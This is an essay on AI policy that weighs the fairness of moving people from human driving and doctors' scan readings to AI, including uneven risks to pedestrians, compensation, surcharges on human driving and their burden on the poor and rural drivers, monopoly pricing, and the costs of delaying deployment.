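The agreement no longer holds if AI makes some people less safe. Suppose 900,000 of the city's residents mostly travel by car and 100,000 mostly walk. Suppose also that the software protects passengers very well but is worse than human drivers at noticing pedestrians. AI still saves 70 people, but only two of them are walkers, while all 10 new victims are.

| | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with AI | Change in yearly risk per 100,000 people |
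|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | 80 | 12 | 8.9 to 1.3 |
| Walkers | 20 | 28 | 20 to 28 |
| Everyone | 100 | 40 | 10 to 4 |

Someone who only counts deaths would still switch. But pedestrians can't be told that the switch is good for them, since it raises their risk by 40% and many of them will never ride in the cars.

Now suppose the city makes driverless cars slow down wherever people are walking. Walkers' deaths return to 20, but the slower taxis attract fewer riders, so riders' deaths rise from 12 to 22. The total is 42 instead of 40, so the city should reject the speed limit if only the total matters. But the limit looks better if we compare the risks to individuals, because it lowers each walker's risk by 8 in 100,000 and raises each rider's by only about 1 in 100,000. Riders would also remain far safer than they were with human drivers. Two more deaths a year matter, but the speed limit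 still seems justified, because the city could then defend the switch to every resident.

The philosopher Norman Daniels argued in 2012 that people can reasonably disagree about how much extra weight a concentrated risk deserves, and that a fair public process should settle the question. Daniels later edited *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015) with Glenn Cohen and Nir Eyal, and its contributors disagree too. In one chapter, Frick considers whether money for fighting HIV should go to treating people who are already ill or to preventing new infections. In the city, a fair process would at least include publishing walkers' deaths separately and letting walkers argue for the speed limit before the cars arrive.

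For patients with rare conditions, the answer depends on whether the hospital can identify them. In the earlier example, the software missed fewer tumours than doctors overall, but four times as many among the 10% of patients who had an unusual kind of tissue. A patient who doesn't know which group they are in should prefer the software. Once the hospital can see the unusual tissue on a patient's scan, that patient should prefer the doctor.

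Under Frick's test for such cases, a policy made up of several steps must be justifiable to each person when each step is taken, given what is known by then. A hospital that recognises the unusual tissue and still relies on the software fails this test, because it can no longer tell that patient that the software gives them the better chance. In this case, respecting the patient's complaint also saves lives. If doctors read the 100 unusual scans and the software reads the other 900, together they miss 55 tumours, compared with 85 for the software alone and 100 for doctors alone.

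The same test applies to Waymo's school-bus fault. Before anyone noticed it, the company could say that its cars lowered the risk for children as well as adults. But in the weeks between finding the cause and finishing the update, Waymo knew that the fault put children getting off school buses at risk, and the cars' good average safety did not justify leaving those children exposed. Keeping the cars away from school buses until the update was ready would have been an adequate response.

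### Can money answer the complaint?

The riders could pay the walkers for their extra risk, and both groups could be better off. The U.S. Department of Transportation values each death prevented at $13.2 million, so fair payment for an added risk of 8 in 100,000 would be about $1,056 a year for each walker. Paying all 100,000 walkers would cost each rider about $117 a year, while the fall in the rider's own risk is worth nearly $1,000.

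But riders' ability to pay doesn't help walkers unless the riders do pay. A walker might also refuse the money, perhaps because they have young children. The official value is an average of what people will accept for small risks, and some people want much more. The speed limit avoids this problem because nobody has to put a price on their own danger.

Paying after an injury works well for a broken leg, because the money can cover the cyclist's medical bills, lost wages and perhaps pain. After a death, it supports the family, who have a claim of their own, but the person with the strongest complaint gets nothing. Paying only the families of the 10 new victims would also be wrong, even if a court could identify them, because the other 30 families have lost just as much. A fund that covers every death regardless of fault would treat all the families alike.

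Compensation doesn't excuse carelessness either. Suppose a maker knows that a $100,000 software fix would prevent one of the 10 deaths. It skips the fix, betting that nobody will die this year and that it won't have to pay a family $250,000, the death benefit in the vaccine program. If someone does die, the family could reasonably feel that the company had bought the right to kill. Paying victims can make a risk fairer when the maker has already done what it reasonably could to reduce it.

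### Causing a death or failing to prevent one

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. If a government that promotes AI causes the 10 deaths, while one that does nothing fails to prevent the 70, then each of the 10 should count for more. The switch would still be justified unless each new victim counted as much as seven of the people saved. In Patrick Lin's first case, with 20,000 saved and 4,000 new victims, the figure is five. In Lin's extreme case, with 32,000 saved and 31,000 new victims, almost any extra weight would rule out the switch.

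On the road, though, the 70 deaths result from risks that drivers impose on others, not simply from a failure to prevent misfortune. A cyclist killed by a driver who runs a red light has the same claim as one killed by faulty software, because someone imposed the risk in both cases. A government that charges drivers for the harm they cause is protecting people from them, and those who pay can still drive. If it charges more than that, or bans them from driving, it takes on more responsibility for what the software does, because it has pushed people into using the software.

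A doctor or diagnostic software that misses a tumour has failed to remove a danger, not created one. There is therefore little reason to count patients whose tumours only the software would miss more heavily than the patients it saves. False alarms are different, because they can lead to an operation that injures a healthy person. Patients may feel this difference too. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff found that people were less averse to betrayal when a safety product harmed them by failing to act. People were also less averse when choosing for someone else, which suggests that a hospital buying software might weigh the risks more evenly than its patients would.

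Officials have their own reason to favour inaction. The participants who heard about driverless cars hitting pedestrians blamed the government heavily, and blamed it more when the crash was severe. An official who approves the software can expect to hear from the families of the 10 but not to be thanked by any of the 70. But the economist Kip Viscusi has pointed out that every victim is identified eventually. Nobody can name the 70 once the software is driving, but until then human drivers kill 100 people in the city every year who can be named, and a legislature could invite their families to testify too.

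## Who would pay if human work cost more, and are there better tools?

If a legislature invited the families of people killed by drivers to testify about making human work cost more, it would also hear from the people who would have to pay. Some of those people could take a driverless taxi instead. Others live where there are none, drive for a living, or run a clinic too small to spread the cost of new software over many patients. Different policies might prevent many of the same injuries while burdening these people less.

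### Calls for a ban

Proposals to ban human driving are easier to find than proposals to tax it. The law professor Michael Dorf argued for a ban in 2016 because it would save lives. In The Conversation's *Driverless cars* (2019), the philosopher Jonathan Webber argued that governments should ban human drivers once driverless cars are on the road. In 2017, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard compared a person who insists on driving, once machines do it more safely, to a drunk robot. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) suggests that people may have to rethink whether ordinary driving is acceptable once automated cars are sold at a similar price.

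Nobody appears to have proposed taxing human driving to move people to AI. Smith came closest, urging governments to expect more of today's drivers partly to promote automation. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic wanted to tax insurance premiums because drivers endanger one another, a reason that applies whatever the alternative to human driving. In medicine, Froomkin and colleagues predicted that courts would come to require AI, but they worried about the result.

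Opponents are already attacking such policies, although nobody has drafted them yet. RedState's *The self-driving car is here* (2025) warns that lawmakers and insurers will use automation to remove drivers from cars entirely. Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* calls it an extraordinary claim that people have a duty to buy a self-driving car, because showing that one choice is good doesn't show that every other choice is wrong. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers a ban politically unfeasible for now and expects human-driven cars to survive much as horse-drawn carriages have.

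### Most Americans trust the human

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that in May 2026, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless car, while 7% thought the driverless car was safer. More people opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own town (51%) than supported it (31%). Enthusiasm for the technology rose with income, with 42% of people in families earning under $50,000 not at all enthusiastic, compared with 24% in families earning $100,000 or more.

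In a Pew Research Center survey, 5% of Americans said they had ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had taken a ride, 40% were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of everyone else. People who already liked the idea were probably more willing to try it, so the ride may explain only part of that gap. But opinion is also more favorable in San Francisco, where the cars are a common sight. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports that 42% of voters surveyed there thought the cars were a good thing and 18% took a negative view.

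In another YouGov poll, 78% said they would pick a taxi with a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. A surcharge could get some of them to switch. But if they prefer human drivers because of a mistaken belief about safety, publishing crash records and offering free first rides would cost less and annoy fewer people.

The polls on restricting human driving are old. An unscientific one in 2015 found 27% in favour of legal limits, according to Entrepreneur's *Poll*. The next year, a slight plurality of people under 30 told Vox they would favour a ban, according to Mother Jones' *Our Automotive Overlords Are Coming Soon* (2016). Half the country now opposes even allowing driverless taxis nearby, so a charge for refusing to use them would probably be very unpopular.

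### $2,400 a year

By the earlier estimates, human driving causes about 24 cents more unpaid harm per mile than a driverless taxi, after counting the taxi's empty miles. A surcharge of that size would cost a driver $2,400 over 10,000 miles. The average premium for a petrol car in 2026 is $2,218, so the surcharge would slightly more than double what a typical driver pays for insurance.

| Household income | Premium as a share of income | Surcharge | Both |
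|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 7.4% | 8.0% | 15.4% |
| $60,000 | 3.7% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| $150,000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Poorer households may drive less and buy cheaper cover, which would shrink the difference, but the burden would still fall most heavily on them. It could be heavier still if insurers set the surcharge themselves, because they might base it on stand-ins for wealth or race. *Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rosenfield 2017), a report for the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, defends a California law that makes insurers give more weight to a driver's safety record than to such stand-ins. A public charge per mile would avoid that danger because it wouldn't depend on who the driver is.

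Most people also have no driverless taxi to switch to. Waymo served 11 cities in spring 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans believe driverless cars are coming for everyone else*. InsideEVs' *How America feels about robotaxis* puts its paid rides at nearly half a million a week, or roughly one ride per American every 13 years. Only 19% of people in the May poll thought driverless taxis operated in their city or town. Someone who drives 18,000 miles a year on rural roads would owe $4,320 and could avoid it only by travelling less. Rural roads have more deaths per mile than city streets, but Edlin and Karaca-Mandic found that an extra vehicle costs other people little where traffic is light. A national rate could therefore overcharge rural drivers, who have the least choice.

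A ride-hailing driver who covers 40,000 miles would owe $9,600. Drivers who don't compete with robotaxis could raise fares and pass most of the surcharge on to passengers. But in cities where robotaxis do compete, which is where the surcharge would work best, drivers who raised fares would lose customers, so their income would fall instead.

The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* defends the loss of these jobs because they pay badly after wear on the driver's car, and because displaced drivers can find other work while unemployment is low. This is only partly reassuring, since people who take badly paid jobs may not have had better offers. Politicians have also noticed the threat to drivers' jobs. A Boston city councillor told Waymo that its service would let people choose "to not support humans", and Massachusetts and Washington State have considered requiring a person in every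 automated vehicle.

Small clinics have a different problem, because part of the cost of software doesn't depend on how many scans they read. In the earlier example, software cost $10 a scan and prevented $15 of harm, but saved the clinic only $3 in malpractice costs. A $12 surcharge on unaided reading would raise that saving to the full $15. Suppose that installing and checking the software also costs $40,000 a year. A hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year would pay $10.40 a scan, which is less than $15, so it would switch. A clinic that reads 5,000 would pay $18 a scan, so it would keep reading unaided and owe $60,000 a year in surcharges.

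The clinic is right not to switch, since it would spend $18 a scan to prevent $15 of harm. But the surcharge might force it to close, and its patients could lose scans that do far more good than harm. If eight such clinics shared the $40,000, the cost would fall to $11 a scan and all of them would gain by switching. Helping small clinics share the cost would be better than penalizing them with a surcharge.

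### Sending the money back

A government could return the revenue in equal payments to every adult. If adults drive 10,000 miles a year on average, each would receive $2,400. People who drove less than average would receive more than they paid, and drivers would still have a reason to switch because each mile would still cost 24 cents.

| Invented case | Miles a year | Surcharge | Net effect after payment |
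|---|---|---|---|
| City resident without a car | 0 | $0 | +$2,400 |
| Low-income commuter | 6,000 | $1,440 | +$960 |
| Rural worker | 18,000 | $4,320 | −$1,920 |
| Full-time ride-hailing driver | 40,000 | $9,600 | −$7,200 |

Paying the resident without a car may look odd, but that person faces danger from other people's driving and currently gets nothing for it.

Equal payments solve much of the income problem but do little for rural workers, who would lose more as driving moved to AI. If half of all miles moved to AI and those miles carried no charge, each adult's payment would fall to $1,200. The rural worker, who would still have no robotaxi, would then lose $3,120 a year instead of $1,920. So the payments can't replace an exemption for places without AI.

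### Is driving a freedom worth protecting?

Many people like to drive, and some have other reasons to prefer it. The Argument mentions the appeal of a car without cameras on every side or a large company involved. In the TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a University of Texas survey of 8,567 people, three in four wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong. But driverless cars give freedom to people who can't drive.

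Sparrow and Howard's case for a ban on human driving rests on a right not to face unnecessary risks from others. A defender of driving can answer that people already impose such risks for fun. A Sunday pleasure drive adds the whole risk of a car trip, since the driver could have stayed at home, while driving to work instead of taking a robotaxi adds only the difference in risk between the two. So if the pleasure drive violates nobody's rights, the commute doesn't either.

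This is a good argument against treating drivers as wrongdoers, but it is weaker when an AI could drive more safely. Going by Waymo's injury crashes, choosing to drive instead of letting the AI drive adds risk equal to 82% of an average driver's. Speeding that doubles an average driver's risk adds 100%, and few people think the police should ignore it. But a sober, careful driver adds less risk than either, and a ban would treat that driver the same as riskier ones.

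A charge leaves people freer to drive than a ban does, but a rich person can keep that freedom more easily than a poor person who cares about it just as much. Equal payments reduce that unfairness, which is a stronger reason for them than their popularity.

### When one company sells the alternative

If only one or two companies sell the safer service, they could raise their prices when human driving becomes more expensive. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models such a market. In the model, many firms sell ordinary cars at cost, while one company makes all the driverless ones. That company decides whether to invest in better safety technology and then sets a price. Drivers choose a car, and whoever controls the car decides how much care to take.

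A person who buys the driverless car no longer has to drive carefully or pay for crashes. The most a driver will pay for it is

*P* = *cx* + *D*

where *x* is the amount of care the driver would otherwise take, *c* is the cost of each unit of it, and *D* is what the driver expects to pay for harm to others. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing, so *D* is zero. Under strict liability, *D* is all the harm that careful driving still causes.

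Suppose driving carefully costs someone $200 a year in effort and still causes $1,000 of harm. That person would pay up to $200 for the driverless car under negligence and up to $1,200 under strict liability. In the model, the company charges drivers who find care most burdensome the maximum they would pay, so they gain nothing by switching.

De Chiara and colleagues compare four combinations of rules.

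| Rule for drivers | Rule for the maker | Adoption | Investment in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | Can be too low | Efficient, unless better technology would lead the maker to cut its price to reach more drivers |
| Negligence | Negligence | Often lower still | Always too low |
| Negligence | Strict liability | Less incentive than with negligence for both | Could be more or less than with strict liability for both |
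| Strict liability | Negligence | Too much incentive | Could be more or less than with strict liability for both |

Strict liability for both sides does best overall. Negligence leads to too little investment because a maker that meets the required standard owes nothing for the remaining crashes and so has no incentive to prevent them. Adoption can be too low even under the best rule. For example, a company might make cars for $700 each and have 50 potential buyers who would pay $1,200 and another 50 who would pay $900. Selling to everyone at $900 makes a profit of $20,000, but selling to half of them at $1,200 makes $25,000, so the company charges $1,200 and the other half keep driving themselves.

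The last combination resembles Abbott's plan to judge makers by negligence and people by what AI would have done. De Chiara and colleagues examine a similar rule, under which drivers count as negligent if they should have switched to a driverless car, and find that it lets the maker charge more. They recommend strict liability while the technology is developing and perhaps negligence once it matures, because negligence gives pedestrians and other potential victims more reason to take care. They also find that owners would use driverless cars too much if only the maker paid for crashes, so they recommend that owners also pay the state after a crash. A taxi company can limit overuse by charging per mile.

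The model has no surcharge, but one would affect the driver's choice in the same way as *D*. Take the driver who would pay $200 under negligence, and a driverless car that costs its maker $700 a year and causes $400 of harm. A $1,000 surcharge lets the maker charge $1,200. The driver switches and is $1,000 worse off, victims suffer $600 less harm, and the maker earns $500, so society gains $100. But the driver's money goes to the maker, so the government collects no surcharge from that driver that it could return. With enough competition, the price would be $700 and the driver would lose only $500.

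A real company would not capture every dollar of the surcharge, because its customers differ and some would refuse a higher price. Waymo may also face more rivals soon. Gizmodo reports that Uber plans its own fleet with two carmakers. Still, a government should check fares before and after any surcharge. If robotaxi fares rise by nearly as much as the surcharge, the policy mostly moves money from passengers to the company.

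### What waiting costs

The best-known argument for putting automated cars on the road early comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND. It models American road deaths under different assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the software improves. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios.

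| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at the start, compared with people | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Years to reach 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than people by 2035, partly because they learn from all the driving. Across the scenarios, waiting never saved more lives in the long run. Waiting could match an early start only if the software improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. Kalra's husband was running a driverless vehicle company at the time, though RAND says neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

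Something close to the case described as implausible then happened. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers while covering less than 0.01% of American miles. One company was able to make its cars much safer than human drivers using a fairly small fleet, so the choice between starting early and waiting for safer cars was less stark than it looked in 2017. The finding that delay leads to more deaths has held up better, and delaying a car that is already 82% safer leads to more deaths than delaying one that is 10% safer.

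Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry, and thought the right time to introduce driverless cars was when their safety was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. One crash did end Cruise's driverless taxi service, but Waymo kept growing. Public opinion can still change quickly. In an essay on robotaxis and congestion in Britain, O'Malley (2026) writes that after a Waymo and a motorbike collided in London in June 2026, many people online took a photograph of the scene as proof that the cars were dangerous. A surcharge would give those people a second grievance, because they would be paying for not using the cars they feared.

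### Five tools

Where a law blocks safer AI, removing that law is the cheapest way to spread the technology. The clearest case is a rule requiring a person in every automated taxi. If that person earns $20 an hour and the taxi averages 15 miles an hour, the rule adds $1.33 a mile, more than five times the 24-cent surcharge. Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026) attacks politicians who oppose the cars despite the cars' low injury claims. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, is sceptical of promises that the roads will be safe if regulators just get out of the way. A permit with conditions could address both concerns. In a June poll by a campaign group, at least 80% of people in three Texas cities wanted companies to report every collision to the government, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026).

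A subsidy would avoid charging drivers, but much of it would go to people who already ride. Waymo provides about half a million rides a week, or 26 million a year. If a subsidy of $1 a ride increased that by 10%, it would cost $28.6 million and add 2.6 million rides, which is $11 per extra ride. An extra five-mile ride that replaced driving would prevent about $1.20 of harm. Most of the $11 would go to riders or the company rather than being wasted, but taxpayers in towns without robotaxis would be paying for cheaper taxis in San Francisco.

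Lighter liability costs the government nothing, but injured people bear more of their own losses. Rosenfield regards it as a bailout that distorts competition. A mandate would in theory work fastest, but it would be the worst option for anyone the AI serves badly.

| Tool | Speed | Cost | Fairness | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge | Moderate, and only where AI is available | Drivers pay, though the state can return the money | Poor without equal payments and exemptions | Easy to repeal, but people may have sold their cars |
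| Subsidy | Moderate | High for taxpayers | Favours cities that have AI | Recipients will resist losing it |
| Mandate | Fast once in force | High for people with unusual needs | Ignores how much anyone values driving | Hard, because skills and cars disappear |
| Lighter liability | Uncertain | Falls on victims | Poor unless a fund pays them | Hard once companies rely on it |
| Removing legal bars | Fast where law is the obstacle | Low | Leaves the choice to users, but costs drivers work | Easy, since a regulator can suspend a permit |

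Legal changes should come before a surcharge, because a surcharge makes little sense while the state is keeping the safer option off the road. But legal changes can't bring robotaxis to a town where they would lose money, and they don't make drivers pay for the harm they cause.

Targeting dangerous drivers may also work better than a general surcharge. The Argument opposes banning human drivers but would take licences from dangerous ones more readily. Courts hesitate to do this now because a person without a car may be unable to get to work, but robotaxis remove much of that problem. In the earlier insurance example, moving the 20 most dangerous of 100 drivers to AI would prevent more harm than moving the other 80.

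### Conditions for a surcharge

A legislature that still wanted a surcharge could tie it to the evidence with a simple rule:

*charge per mile* = *g* × *L*

*L* is a cautious estimate of how much less unpaid harm AI causes per mile than human drivers in that area. It is the low end of the margin of error, or zero if that is negative. *g* is a share that starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 a year until it reaches 1. If the best estimate is 24 cents and the low end is 15, the charge begins at 1.5 cents a mile, or $150 for 10,000 miles, and rises by 1.5 cents a year. An independent agency would update *L* every few months from crash data that the companies must supply. If a software update made AI no safer than human drivers, *L* would fall to zero and the charge would end without a vote.

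The charge should apply only to trips that AI can serve. One test would be whether a car arrives within ten minutes for 95% of requests, at any hour. Waymo stopped using freeways after its cars failed in construction zones, so a charge on trips that need a freeway would have had to stop the same day. Drivers carrying heavy tools should be exempt everywhere, as should emergency workers and disabled people whose adapted cars do what a robotaxi can't. For scans, the charge would cover only the kinds of reading where a trial has shown that software helps, and a clinic could avoid it by using the software alongside its radiologist.

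Affordability is the hardest condition to meet. If a robotaxi costs $2 a mile, and fuel and wear on a car someone already owns cost 30 cents, a charge of 24 cents would mostly raise money from owners without persuading many to leave the car at home. It could move riders from human-driven taxis to driverless ones, whose prices are closer, but that puts the burden on people who drive for a living. A city could start with taxi trips and give the revenue to existing drivers as fixed payments based on their past mileage. Drivers would get the money even if they quit, and those who kept driving could put it toward the charge. The city could extend the charge to private cars once at least two robotaxi companies compete and fares have come down.
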